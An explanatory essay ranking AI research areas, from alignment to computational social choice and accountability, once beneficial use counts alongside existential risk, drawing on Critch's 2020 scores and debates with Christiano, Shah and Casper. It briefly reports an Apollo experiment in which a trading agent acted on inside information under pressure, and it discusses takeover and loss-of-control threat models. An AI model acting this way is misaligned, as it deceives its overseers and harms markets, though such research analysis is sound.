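# Ranking AI research areas by importance when beneficial use counts as well as existential risk

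## What is being ranked, and how importance is measured

Researchers who want artificial intelligence to go well work on very different things. Some try to get AI systems to follow their developers' intentions. Others look inside neural networks to find out how they arrive at their outputs (interpretability), study algorithms that turn many people's preferences into a group decision (computational social choice), draft rules for AI companies, or build tools for medicine and public administration. People and money are limited, so funders and researchers have to choose among these areas. Usually they are deciding where one more person should work, as when a foundation can pay one more salary or a graduate student picks a thesis topic.

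*Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview with the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes a mathematical model that his colleague Max Dalton built to track how extra funding and staff turn into progress on a safety problem. The model suited technical research better than research on strategy, where progress is harder to quantify. The work was meant to lower the risk of catastrophe. But AI could also bring large benefits, and an area that does little to prevent a catastrophe might do a lot to bring them about. Whether counting these benefits changes the order of the areas depends on definitions and some arithmetic.

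### The goals that people run together

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley distinguishes several goals that people often treat as one, then scores ten areas of AI research. He defines a research area as a topic on which groups already work and publish, not a direction in which he would like the field to move.

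*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a loss about as bad and as permanent. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes the "lock-in of a worse future", which would cover a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. The guide also compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but vastly worse if future generations count too. This is why existential risks carry so much weight in some rankings.

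*Existential safety* means preventing AI technology from posing risks of that size. It is a special case of *AI safety*, which also covers smaller risks, such as a self-driving car braking too late. Critch objects to using the two terms as synonyms, because a field that is mostly about cars and chatbots can grow without anyone paying attention to extinction.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to try to do what its user or developer wants. Critch notes that some people write "succeed" instead of "try". A system that tries to book the cheapest flight but misreads the fare table meets the "try" definition (intent alignment) but not the "succeed" definition (impact alignment). Some people use the word far more broadly, to mean AI technology as a whole serving human values. Any research that helps humanity then counts as alignment research by definition, which leaves no dispute about rankings.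 The dispute arises only under the narrow sense, which concerns one system and the person or institution it works for.

*Governance* means identifying and enforcing norms for AI developers and AI systems. Critch distinguishes it from *AI ethics*, the debate over which principles developers and systems should follow, because governance puts more emphasis on enforcement. He thinks governance, at least in democracies, already deals with the broad goal that some people call alignment, and he suggests the name "humanitarian AI governance" for governance that benefits most or all people.

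*Beneficial use* is deployment of AI that makes people's lives or institutions better, as distinct from avoiding harm. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, open by saying that AI might alleviate poverty, automate medical research, speed up clean energy and enhance human cognition. They then set these benefits aside, arguing that extinction would forfeit all of them and that researchers already talk plenty about the benefits of their work. They also argue that "benefit to humanity" is harder to define than extinction. Nearly everyone can agree on what human extinction is and that it would be bad, but benefit has to be defined from individual preferences that are vague, changeable and in conflict.

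Those are decent reasons for narrowing a report, but they aren't evidence that the benefits are small. Critch and Krueger write that leaving a topic out is not a judgment of its importance. So their survey of 29 research directions, and the scores Critch published later the same year, cover only part of an area's value. A ranking by total value also has to count the benefits.

The two parts overlap, though, so a single piece of research can count toward both. Critch and Krueger argue that an AI system that provably benefited all of humanity would have to preserve humanity's ability to avoid extinction, and that techniques for handling global risks might also help secure global benefits.

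### One person or many, one system or many

Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people hand over tasks they want done. They label each case by the number of people, then the number of systems.

- *Single/single*: one person asks one chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord.
- *Single/multi*: one person plans a trip with several AI agents, where one looks for flights, another books rooms and another keeps to the budget.
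- *Multi/single*: the residents of a block of flats share one system that sets the heating, and they disagree about the temperature.
- *Multi/multi*: thousands of drivers use navigation apps from several companies, and the apps send them all down the same side street.

In the last example, every app may be doing exactly what its driver wants, and the street still jams. Aligning each app more closely with its driver might not clear the jam. Below, *coordination research* means research on problems of this kind, in which many people, institutions and AI systems have to decide together, cooperate or hold one another to account. Alignment research in the narrow sense is mostly single/single.

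A "single" stakeholder can be one person or an institution that is organised and united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that condition. Critch later added the labels zero/single and zero/multi for research that involves no human stakeholder, such as training software agents to play against one another.

A single/single situation may not stay that way for long. Suppose one team builds one powerful system that does what the team asks. Outsiders will want a share of the control. Team members may disagree about how to use the system, perhaps because they never settled this while success seemed unlikely. The team can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is that soon after somebody solves delegation from one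 person to one powerful system, there will probably be incentives for more people and more systems to become involved. The thesis leaves open whether they would cope with the new situation. The labels matter for a ranking because research suited to the first situation may be poorly suited to the one that follows.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Suppose that the good done by an area can be expressed in some unit. The useful quantity for a funder is then the good done per extra researcher or extra dollar. Nobody can observe it directly. Cotton-Barratt, in his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, proposed splitting it into a product of three ratios, each easier to estimate than the whole:

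$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra researcher}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more researchers}} \times \frac{\text{\% more researchers}}{\text{extra researcher}}$$

The intermediate units cancel, which leaves good done per extra researcher on both sides. With $V$ for value, $s$ for the share of the problem solved and $W$ for the total work going into it, the same identity reads

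$$\frac{dV}{dW} = \frac{dV}{ds} \times \frac{ds}{dW/W} \times \frac{1}{W}.$$

*Scale* is the value of solving one more percent of the problem. *Tractability* is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in work would solve. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* expresses it as the fraction of the remaining problem that would go away if direct effort doubled. *Neglectedness*, which Cotton-Barratt prefers to call uncrowdedness, is one divided by the total work on the problem. For example, one extra researcher adds 2% to a field of 50 and 0.1% to a field of 1,000.

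Cotton-Barratt concedes that the split is mathematically trivial. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that the identity holds whatever the relation between effort and results, so by itself it doesn't show how promising future work is, and all the information comes from the estimates. With the further assumption that scale and tractability stay constant as an area grows, the formula implies that progress is logarithmic, so going from 50 researchers to 100 solves as much of a problem as going from 1,000 to 2,000. 80,000 Hours thinks returns across a problem area do usually diminish in about this way, because people take the best opportunities first.

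The estimates can go wrong in ways that are particularly relevant to AI. Tractability is typically the hardest to judge, since it requires forecasting research that nobody has done yet. Rankings also depend on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to rank above a broad one, such as "global health", so a promising area of interpretability will look better than "alignment" as a whole, even when that area is part of alignment. Much of the effort on a problem can also come from companies that work on it for their own reasons. 80,000 Hours usually counts only deliberate effort under neglectedness, then lowers the tractability score to allow for the rest. That adjustment could be large for alignment, because developers have commercial motives to make their products follow instructions.

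Cotton-Barratt and Critch also mean different things by "neglect." Cotton-Barratt's term measures how much work is being done, while Critch's scores measure how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks the world needs. A field with many researchers but no progress is therefore neglected by Critch's measure but not by Cotton-Barratt's, and putting Critch's scores into Cotton-Barratt's formula would give meaningless results.

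### Total importance and marginal value

Cotton-Barratt's talk compares doing good to searching for gold. If a small deposit lies near the surface and a huge one lies deep underground, the first digger should go to the small one, where the gold comes out easily, and the next ten should go to the large one. Which site has priority therefore depends on the measure. *Absolute* priority is about how much total effort the world should devote to a site, and *marginal* priority is about where one more digger would do the most good. Cotton-Barratt recommends the marginal measure for individuals and small groups and, in many cases, the absolute measure for society as a whole.

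Much of the apparent disagreement about AI research comes from confusing how important a problem is with how valuable it would be for one more researcher to work on it. Alignment can be the most important problem even if the next researcher should work on something else.

An invented example shows how benefits enter the calculation. Area A has 1,000 researchers, and solving its problem would be worth 100 units if only extinction counts. Area B has 50 researchers and would be worth 4 units on the same basis. Both areas have a tractability of 1, so the marginal value of each is its worth divided by its number of researchers. Counting beneficial uses as well adds 10 units to A and 6 to B.

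| Invented figures | Researchers | Worth, extinction only | Marginal value | Worth with benefits | Marginal value with benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 110 | 0.11 |
| Area B | 50 | 4 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.20 |

If only extinction counts, the next researcher should join A. If benefits count too, B is almost twice as good a choice, even though A's total importance is still eleven times B's. Including benefits adds more to A's total than to B's, but B has one-twentieth as many staff, so its gain per person is larger.

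Even with the reversal, only some researchers should leave A, because B's advantage shrinks as it becomes more crowded. If returns are logarithmic, the best split of the 1,050 researchers is in proportion to the value of each area, which gives B about 88 people. So roughly 38 should move from A to B, leaving 962 in A. On the extinction-only figures, B should have about 40 people, 10 fewer than it has now.

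A difference in tractability could restore the original order. If an extra 1% of effort solved twice as much of A's problem as of B's, and each area's staffing and importance stayed the same, A's marginal value with benefits counted would be 0.22 and B's would be 0.20.

The weakest step in the example is adding benefits to extinction risk, because it requires an exchange rate between them. The 80,000 Hours scoring table equates a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction with saving a billion years of healthy life every year, but 80,000 Hours describes trade-offs of this kind as extremely uncertain and very sensitive to a person's values and worldview. The example's invented figures show this sensitivity. If benefits deserve a tenth of the weight that the example gives them, they add 1 unit to A and 0.6 to B, the marginal values become 0.101 and 0.092, and A ranks above B again. The order flips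 when benefits carry about 18% of the stated weight, so two people who agree on every fact about both areas could still disagree about where the next researcher should go.

80,000 Hours also advises scoring a problem only on the yardstick where it has its largest effect. This changes the score little when one effect is ten or a hundred times the others, as is common on a table whose rows go up in factors of ten. When the effects are close in size, it understates the problem's importance. In the example, it would count B's 6 units of benefits but leave out its 4 units of extinction risk, giving a marginal value of 0.12 instead of 0.20.

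### Four answers

Those who put alignment first can draw on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument, made in reply to Critch, that highly competent AI systems might try to do things nobody wants, and that developers would reduce this risk if they could control what their systems try to do. Critch scores research on collective decisions and accountability well above preference learning, a part of alignment, because he expects the hardest dangers to come from interactions among many people and many systems. Others look for ways to improve the futures in which humanity survives, because it could survive and still end up with a small fraction of the value it could have had. Some favour research on beneficial uses, together with tools that help people coordinate, because they think many of the benefits will arrive only if many parties act together.

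## The case for putting alignment research first

Critch saw two ways in which alignment research might help prevent extinction, and he disliked both. People could treat alignment as a metaphor for steering AI's effects on the whole world, which he thought skips over the interactions among many people and many systems. Or somebody could use aligned systems to make the world safer by governing powerful technology, which he considered close to taking over the world. In a 2020 comment on Critch's post, Christiano agreed that nobody should take over the world, but he thought Critch had left out the direct path. It goes roughly like this:

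1. AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants.
2. If they are much more competent than people, this could be very bad.
3. Developers who can better control what their systems try to do are more likely to get systems that try to do what the developers want.
4. A system that tries to do what its developer wants is much safer than one that tries to do what nobody wants.
5. Without further research, developers won't have enough control, and some of them will deploy their systems anyway.

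If all five premises are true, alignment research lowers the risk. Christiano stated premises 1 to 3 directly. Premises 4 and 5 are replies to objections he listed when he asked Critch where they disagreed.

So far this is only an argument for working on alignment. To put alignment first, its defenders need a sixth premise, that an extra researcher would lower the risk at least as much in alignment as in any other area.

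### Where opponents part ways with the argument

*Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, an essay about the behaviour of language models, rejects premise 1. One of its examples is an experiment by the testing organisation Apollo, in which a trading agent built on ChatGPT bought shares on inside information after its colleagues pressured it. The author's explanation is that the agent guessed what its managers wanted. Such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when Apollo's instructions strongly discouraged it. The author adds that nobody had yet seen these models plan a takeover in their written reasoning. They may have been too weak for a takeover to be worth planning, but the author answers that they were also too weak to hide their plans. That is a decent answer for a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, but later models overtook it long ago. Christiano's argument is about systems much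 more competent than people, and the essay has no evidence about those.

Other opponents accept that misaligned systems are dangerous but doubt premise 4, because they don't think obedient systems are safe enough. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is by someone who works on alignment and thinks it solvable, at least for systems that follow one person's intent, but who wondered whether to keep helping. After discussion with readers, the author concluded that humanity could survive a handful of superhuman systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless those systems found ways to coordinate that no human has thought of.

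Critch rejects premise 5 because he expects companies to solve most of alignment for commercial reasons. Nisan, another commenter on his post, replied that companies will also have reasons to ship products with "slipshod alignment". Nisan would accept Critch's view only if alignment were so easy that any product that passed internal review and didn't immediately provoke lawsuits would not end the world.

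Critch rejects the sixth premise too. He assigns the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. This matters more for the ranking than his views on companies, because he could change his mind about their incentives and still think other problems pose the bigger risks.

### Why the benefits might depend on alignment

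A ranking that counts beneficial use could still put alignment first, if most of the benefits depend on alignment. The simplest version of this argument is that people can't get much good out of a system that doesn't do what they ask. Suppose a city uses an AI system to schedule repairs to public housing. If the system learns to close requests without getting the repairs done, the tenants gain nothing, and the city may take months to notice. Daniel Filan, also commenting on Critch's post, described alignment as a way for people to build powerful systems that behave as planned, whether to do useful work directly or to help regulate other AI systems. Critch writes that to do good things for someone, a machine will probably need to understand what "good for you" means.

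How far this supports *more* alignment research depends on the use. A chatbot that drafts letters is already useful when it makes occasional mistakes, and its maker has customers to keep. The argument is stronger for tasks that AI systems will carry out very often and where a single failure would be serious. Critch has a calculation that helps here, although he made it about extinction. Suppose that society repeats some operation a million times, such as handing a task to an AI system. To be just 55% sure that every one of them goes safely, it has to be about 99.99994% sure of each:

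$$0.9999994^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.55$$

The calculation assumes that the operations are independent, and boiler repairs don't require this level of reliability. But a society that wants to use AI for work in which one failure could be catastrophic will need much more reliable systems than one that only wants help writing letters.

Nisan argued that some methods in computational social choice, which Critch ranks far above alignment, may presuppose an agent that reliably follows instructions. Once somebody knows how to build an agent that does what one person wants, they can build one that helps two people draw up an incomplete contract (an agreement that leaves some future situations open) for their mutual benefit, within limits written by a third person. That agent has to understand what both parties want and obey those limits while it negotiates, and Nisan suspected that slipshod alignment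 wouldn't be enough. Another commenter expected that fairness would also require more than slipshod alignment, because people's preferences about it probably have no simple mathematical formula and a system would have to learn them, but found it plausible that companies would make the necessary progress anyway.

This is a good reason not to deploy such agents before alignment works. It is a weaker reason to delay research on them, because what is needed to use a method safely may not be needed to study it. Economists and mathematicians worked on voting rules long before software could negotiate a contract. An obedient agent also leaves much of the problem of combining people's preferences unsolved. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy considered a case where a few AI systems had to serve a whole population. Somebody would still have to decide how to combine everyone's wishes into the systems'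 instructions, and a powerful system might amplify any fault in that decision.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, defended alignment on Critch's own terms. Critch judges technical research largely by whether it helps society to make and meet *governance demands*, meaning social or political pressure for AI to produce or avoid some effect on society. Shah expected most of these demands to take the form "please make your AI systems satisfy property P", where P is a fuzzy phrase such as "be fair". Engineers can't put a phrase like that straight into a training process, so Shah proposed the following steps:

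1. Work out which behaviours satisfy P and which don't.
2. Turn those judgments into a training signal that makes the system behave in the desired way. Shah calls this the *specification problem*. Common approaches have the system imitate people, learn from people's comparisons of two outputs, or learn from their corrections.
3. Use research on *out-of-distribution robustness*, which means reliability in situations unlike those in training, to make sure that the system still satisfies P after its release.

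He expected this to work within a decade for some demands, such as ensuring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

If Shah is right, two of the areas Critch scored lowest, preference learning and out-of-distribution robustness, are among the best ways to meet the demands Critch cares about. But his defence doesn't cover all of preference learning. Critch listed six papers as good examples of the area, and Shah counted four of them as clear work on the specification problem. He was less excited about a paper on learning people's biases, though he was its first author.

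Shah's method also works only if people can manage its first step, which is to tell fair behaviour from unfair behaviour when they see it. If they can't, they have nothing to train on, and better robustness will only preserve their mistakes. Christiano suspected the real disagreement over robustness was about this step. He said many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if it had turned up in training. On that view, keeping a good property after release is a large part of the problem. Critch may think the hard part is testing for the property.

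Nisan added that better alignment techniques might make governance demands easier to enforce. A company can resist a rule by claiming that nobody knows how to comply with it. Once researchers have published a way to stop AI products from doing things that "literally no one wants", regulators can reasonably insist that companies use it. But the same techniques would build a bad definition of fairness into a system as reliably as a good one, and alignment research in the narrow sense has no method for choosing between them.

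### What can be repaired later

If the benefits of AI go mostly to people who were already rich, later governments can tax the winners, subsidise access or change the law. Nobody can do any of this if people have permanently lost control to AI systems with other aims. So, the argument goes, researchers should first make sure that people stay in control and improve the distribution of benefits afterwards.

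Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this argument is when a bad distribution can be fixed. Suppose the future lasts 10,000 years, and a bad distribution wastes half of each year's value until somebody fixes it. If the chance of a fix is 2% a year, the bad period lasts 50 years on average and wastes 0.25% of the future's value. A permanent loss of control at the start destroys all of it, or 400 times as much.

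Adding a 1% chance that nobody can ever fix the bad distribution raises the expected loss by about 0.5 percentage points, twice the expected loss from the repairable cases. A small chance of permanence is enough to account for most of the expected loss, so the argument from irreversibility depends on the assumption that people will be able to repair their mistakes.

Concentrated power could break that assumption. Kosoy distinguished three outcomes. If no user can align powerful AI, the future contains virtually nothing that people value. If AI obeys only a small part of the population, that minority may gain absolute power and abuse it. If AI serves humanity as a whole, everyone benefits. She thought rule by a minority was arguably better than misaligned AI, but could imagine cases where it was worse. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* goes further, suggesting that a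 world run by some humans could very plausibly have negative value, while a world run by AI might have zero value. Even a writer who expects alignment by default wants to "ensure nobody becomes God-Emperor Forever".

One reader of *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* made a case for alignment that also bears on whether people could repair such a world. The reader argued that powerful people treat others decently partly because they need them, since workers can strike and citizens can make trouble. If AI can do every job, this dependence disappears, and so do the institutions that rely on it. The reader concluded that people would then be safe only if the AI systems themselves valued people who had no power. Alignment in the narrow sense, where AI systems do what they are asked, doesn't ensure this. A ruler with such systems would need nobody's labour and might have little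 reason to fear a revolt, so his subjects could be unable to repair anything. Alignment research that makes systems more obedient could therefore increase the risk of permanent rule by such a person, even while it reduces another permanent risk.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, considers global domination by a few people unlikely because existing power structures are hard to overthrow. He notes that nuclear weapons could have made it possible in the 1940s, but no country managed it. The same structures would presumably also hinder an AI system that tried to take over, at least until it was much more capable than the people defending them. His argument is therefore a reason to think that permanent rule by a few and a permanent AI takeover are both less likely, and it does little to show which deserves more research.

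Christiano asked Kosoy why a group that gained far more power than everyone else would use whatever methods for collective decisions researchers had invented. Kosoy thought regulation might have to spread control over AI more widely, and that technical research could help by giving regulators something to propose. But if Christiano's doubt is justified, the danger of permanent tyranny is a reason to work on laws and checks on power before any group becomes that powerful. That danger doesn't automatically make designing better voting methods more valuable. The argument from irreversibility puts alignment ahead of work on benefits that a later generation could redistribute, but not ahead of work that prevents a permanent tyranny.

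### Necessary work and the next researcher

Filan concluded that if the arguments for the difficulty of alignment are right, solutions to it are "necessary, but not sufficient" for existential safety. This doesn't establish that the next researcher should work on alignment, because necessary work may already have enough people.

Casper started an argument about this in March 2025 with *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He wrote that alignment could be enough for safety only if no catastrophe came from the combined effects of many systems and if the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI with nuclear technology. Reactors and bombs reliably do what their users intend, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. He wanted the AI safety community to prioritize government capacity, transparency, accountability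 and preparation for disasters.

A commenter replied that alignment is still necessary, that few alignment researchers consider it sufficient, and that the two kinds of work don't compete. The commenter argued that inventing BSL-4, the strictest set of precautions for handling dangerous viruses, wasn't a waste of time just because some scientists work without it. One group should make the technology cheap and easy to use while another campaigns for laboratories to adopt it.

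Casper agreed that it was good to have BSL-4, but complained that AI companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness deserves. He also thought it more likely than not that developers were already good enough at alignment for safety. The commenter objected that he had combined two claims, that alignment is easy and that governance is going badly, and should have written a separate post about each. This criticism is fair, because someone can believe that governance is going badly and still think alignment is very hard.

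The field as a whole can work on both, but a single researcher usually has to choose. Let $a$ be the chance that powerful AI systems try to do what their developers want, and let $g$ be the chance that institutions cope if they do. If a good outcome requires both, its probability is $P = ag$, and

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial a} = g, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial g} = a.$$

Suppose that $a$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.3. Raising $a$ by one percentage point adds 0.3 points to the chance of a good outcome, and raising $g$ by one point adds 0.9. Alignment is still strictly necessary, but a point of progress on institutions is worth three times as much. If the two values were swapped, a point of progress on alignment would be worth three times as much. The formula leaves out how many researchers it takes to gain a point, which could reverse either ranking.

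In an earlier post, Casper argued that to end the period of acute risk, the world needs a regime for powerful AI that is exclusive, benevolent, stable and successful at alignment. Each condition beyond alignment that might fail reduces the value of success at alignment alone. He thought establishing such a regime would be largely a governance problem, and therefore argued for emphasising work other than alignment.

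Someone can also be fairly confident about alignment and still rank it first. Shah estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad alignment failures if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing, which makes $a$ 0.9. But he was much more optimistic than Critch about how governance would go by default. If his optimism meant a $g$ of 0.95, a point on alignment would be worth slightly more than a point on governance. Another commenter on Casper's post gave a reason to expect a high $g$: if people can control or align AI systems much more competent than themselves, greater intelligence will solve most of today's coordination problems, and humanity faces a crucial period of a few decades at most. Christiano also expects institutions to use aligned AI to govern better. People who share this expectation have a strong reason to put alignment first, because they think success there would also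 solve many governance problems.

Christiano's own claim was more modest. He told another commenter that he wasn't taking a strong stand for relying on alignment alone, but wanted to know why Critch considered the alternatives much more important even before accounting for neglectedness.

### If alignment will probably be fine

*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a conversation with an AI safety researcher who was pretty sure that developers would solve alignment by default. When he told people this, they asked whether he was more than 99% sure and suggested that, if not, he should keep working because of the remaining 1%. The post grants that "1% of huge is huge", but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become arguably 100 times less important, and that others should let them step back from it.

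Both points are correct. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe from nearly 100% to 1% divides the scale of the problem by almost 100, and what remains may still be larger than most other problems. However, a small chance of a huge loss is a reason to rank alignment only above areas where no loss of that size is at stake. A 1% chance of losing the whole future may well outweigh better medical records, but not a 5% chance of an equally bad permanent dictatorship, unless alignment is also more tractable or more neglected.

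A person who feels 99% sure that AI will be aligned by default should probably not act on that figure. One reader commented under the post that alignment by default is a minority opinion and that nobody knows how hard the problem is. The author agreed that an all-things-considered view should be much less certain than a personal hunch. For example, giving equal weight to an optimist who puts the risk at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 40% yields an average of 20.5%. That is about half the pessimist's estimate, whereas fully agreeing with the optimist would divide it by 40. Moderate optimism is therefore a reason to work on several research areas but little reason to abandon alignment.

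Still, the size of a risk doesn't show how much another researcher could reduce it. The post's author considers humanity "pretty doomed" if advanced AI arrives soon, improves suddenly and isn't aligned by default, but also worries that concentrating on this case draws people toward plans with serious downsides, such as backing a single project to win the race. If most of the pessimist's 40% comes from situations like that, extra alignment research might change little. The case for putting alignment first is strongest if the problem is moderately hard, so that developers would fail without more researchers but could succeed with them.

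## The case for ranking collective decision-making and accountability above alignment

Critch expects companies to make most of the necessary progress on alignment for their own reasons, and he thinks the worst dangers would remain even if they solved it. In November 2020 he scored ten areas of AI research to help students and established researchers who wanted to reduce existential risk choose what to work on. He gave the highest scores to accountability and interpretability, and the lowest to preference learning and out-of-distribution robustness, both of which Shah later defended as ways to meet society's demands.

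### The ten areas and their scores

- *Accountability in machine learning* makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do, for example when a system wrongly cuts off someone's benefits.
- *Interpretability* makes the reasoning behind a system's outputs understandable to people.
- *Computational social choice* covers methods for group decisions, such as a residents' vote on how to split a city budget.
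- *Fairness in machine learning* alters systems so that their decisions meet some definition of fairness, such as approving equally creditworthy applicants at the same rate.
- *Human-robot interaction* is the design of how people and machines work together, usually with physical robots.
- *Side-effect minimisation* tries to stop a system from doing damage on the way to its goal, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase.
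- *Agent foundations* works out the basic mathematics of agents and their decisions, drawing on decision theory and game theory.
- *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* trains several software agents by trial and error in an environment they share.
- *Preference learning* gets systems to infer what people want, in a form that can guide the systems' actions.
- *Out-of-distribution robustness* is reliability in conditions unlike those in training.

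All scores are out of 10. Critch calls them "entirely subjective" and writes that he deferred to essentially nobody in choosing them. The table lists the areas in order of helpfulness, while Critch lists them from least to most socially complex.

| Area | People/systems | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
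| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
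| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

*Helpfulness* depends on what people are likely to do with an area's results. Critch doesn't assume that only safety-minded projects will use them, so harmful uses lower a score. This makes low scores ambiguous, as a reader called Raemon pointed out. Robustness gets a 1 because Critch sees little use in it for existential safety. Agent foundations gets a 3 because he sees large uses for it, both helpful and harmful. A precise theory of decisions could help people build values into AI systems, or help advertisers control public opinion.

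*Educational value* is how much more effective learning the area would make a researcher who already cares about existential safety. A student who chose areas by this column would start with agent foundations and leave accountability until last, because accountability has so little technical work to learn from.

The neglect scores for 2030 are forecasts. Critch expected every area to become less neglected, with interpretability's score falling from 6 to 2 as companies found they needed it to develop products faster. He added that he might lose enthusiasm for interpretability if commercial or military uses took it over, so its top ranking partly reflected conditions in 2020.

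Alignment has no row because Critch found too little public technical writing on intent alignment to count it as an area. He considered it a direction in which research could go. In his discussion of preference learning, he writes that contributions to alignment are "generally unhelpful to existential safety" for the same reasons as those to preference learning.

### Danger from interactions

Critch believes that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complicated behaviour of many interacting agents, and from people underestimating it. His discussion of side effects shows how this belief affects his scores. If a delivery robot drops its own customer's parcel, that is an accident the company has every reason to prevent. If the robot parks across a wheelchair ramp, it harms a stranger, but a court can still find out whose robot it was. If robots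 from two companies each stop to let the other pass, they may block the ramp all afternoon, though neither would have caused the problem alone.

Critch thinks legal systems handle harms of this last type worst, because they work better when one party is responsible. He also argues that two imperfectly aligned agents make each other's surroundings harder to predict, which leaves each with less capacity to consider bystanders. He gives research on side effects only a 4 because it mostly deals with accidents.

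Christiano suggested that if AI makes society harder to understand, developers could build systems that better represent people's interests in understanding and changing it, which would again be alignment research. Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society healthier, and may speed it toward destruction. A system also has to fit into the society around it, so that outsiders can see what it is doing and tell that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise people will fight over these things. A landlord's AI system might negotiate reasonable rents, but tenants who can't check this have grounds to suspect it and to get aggressive systems of their own. Critch thinks this social fit is necessary to get existential risk below about 3% or 1%.

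The ranking depends on this belief about where the danger lies. The 2020 post supports it with general reasoning about complexity but doesn't work through an example of how extinction could happen. Critch later wrote stories of how such a failure could unfold, and Christiano disputed what they showed about alignment. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from single systems that nobody can control has no reason to accept Critch's ranking, even if everything else he says is true.

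### Work that companies will pay for

The ranking also depends on who would fund each area anyway. Critch expects companies to use preference learning mainly to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on ads. Companies need robustness because a product that fails outside the laboratory is hard to sell. He also thinks progress in both areas mostly lets companies release products earlier.

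Critch makes an exception for robustness research that considers institutions. His example is a 2018 paper by Thomas Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations, which had eight citations when Critch wrote. He found little else like it.

Critch compares his worry to one he had in 2011. After months of thinking about a presentation by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, he decided that deep learning would take off and, contrary to Ng's view, create a need for a lot of alignment work. Many AI researchers told him it was too soon to think about that. By 2020 he expected preference learning and alignment to take off in turn and create a need for what he calls "AI civility", and this time alignment researchers thought it was too soon. The comparison explains why he would rather work on the problem after the current one, but it's weak evidence for doing so. One good forecast about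 deep learning doesn't show that alignment will be solved on schedule, and if it isn't, the next problem may never arrive.

Critch also bases some of his scores partly on how an area affects its researchers. He gives human-robot interaction a 6 largely because it makes researchers think about real people and their vulnerabilities. He would like most of machine learning to move into it, and he puts the chance of that at more than 1% if about 100 more researchers made it their goal. He likes fairness research partly because it gives engineers a sense of civic responsibility, and he marks robustness down because its researchers rarely reflect on the structure of society.

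Christiano objected to this last criticism. He could see how a field's narrow outlook affects what a newcomer learns from colleagues, but not how it affects the value of the field's results. His objection seems right for robustness, where a method works equally well whoever invented it, but less convincing for human-robot interaction, where Critch hopes a large part of the profession will change what it works on.

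### Showing that a demand can be met

Critch's view of how technical research helps at all is the most original part of his argument. His examples of governance demands range from making AI fair to making sure that it doesn't cause human extinction. Lawmakers and professional bodies usually adopt only demands that look technically reasonable. So he wants computer scientists to take three steps:

1. Anticipate a demand that society will probably make in the next 10 to 30 years.
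2. Publish methods that would go some way toward meeting it.
3. Let those methods *legitimise* the demand, by making it common knowledge that companies could comply.

If the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, a company can claim, perhaps sincerely, that the demand is impossible to meet. If the algorithms already exist, that claim is harder to defend, and once one company complies, the others have less excuse not to. Critch insists that researchers shouldn't exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because then nobody would trust them about what is feasible. He considers developing algorithms that make such demands feasible the most important kind of work a computer scientist can do for existential safety. He thinks fairness and interpretability research helps meet demands that people already make, while computational social choice, which he considers even more important,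 helps meet one that is still coming.

Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, accepted the principle in a comment on Critch's post but drew different conclusions. His old employer had to document every step of development and quality assurance, and a regulator could audit the documents and keep the product off the market. Governments could impose the same rules on developers of powerful AI without any new technology, so Holtman saw no need for activists or politicians to wait for advances in interpretability, fairness or accountability. He therefore ranked those three areas lower and corrigibility (research on systems that let people correct them or shut them down) higher, because it has no low-tech substitute.

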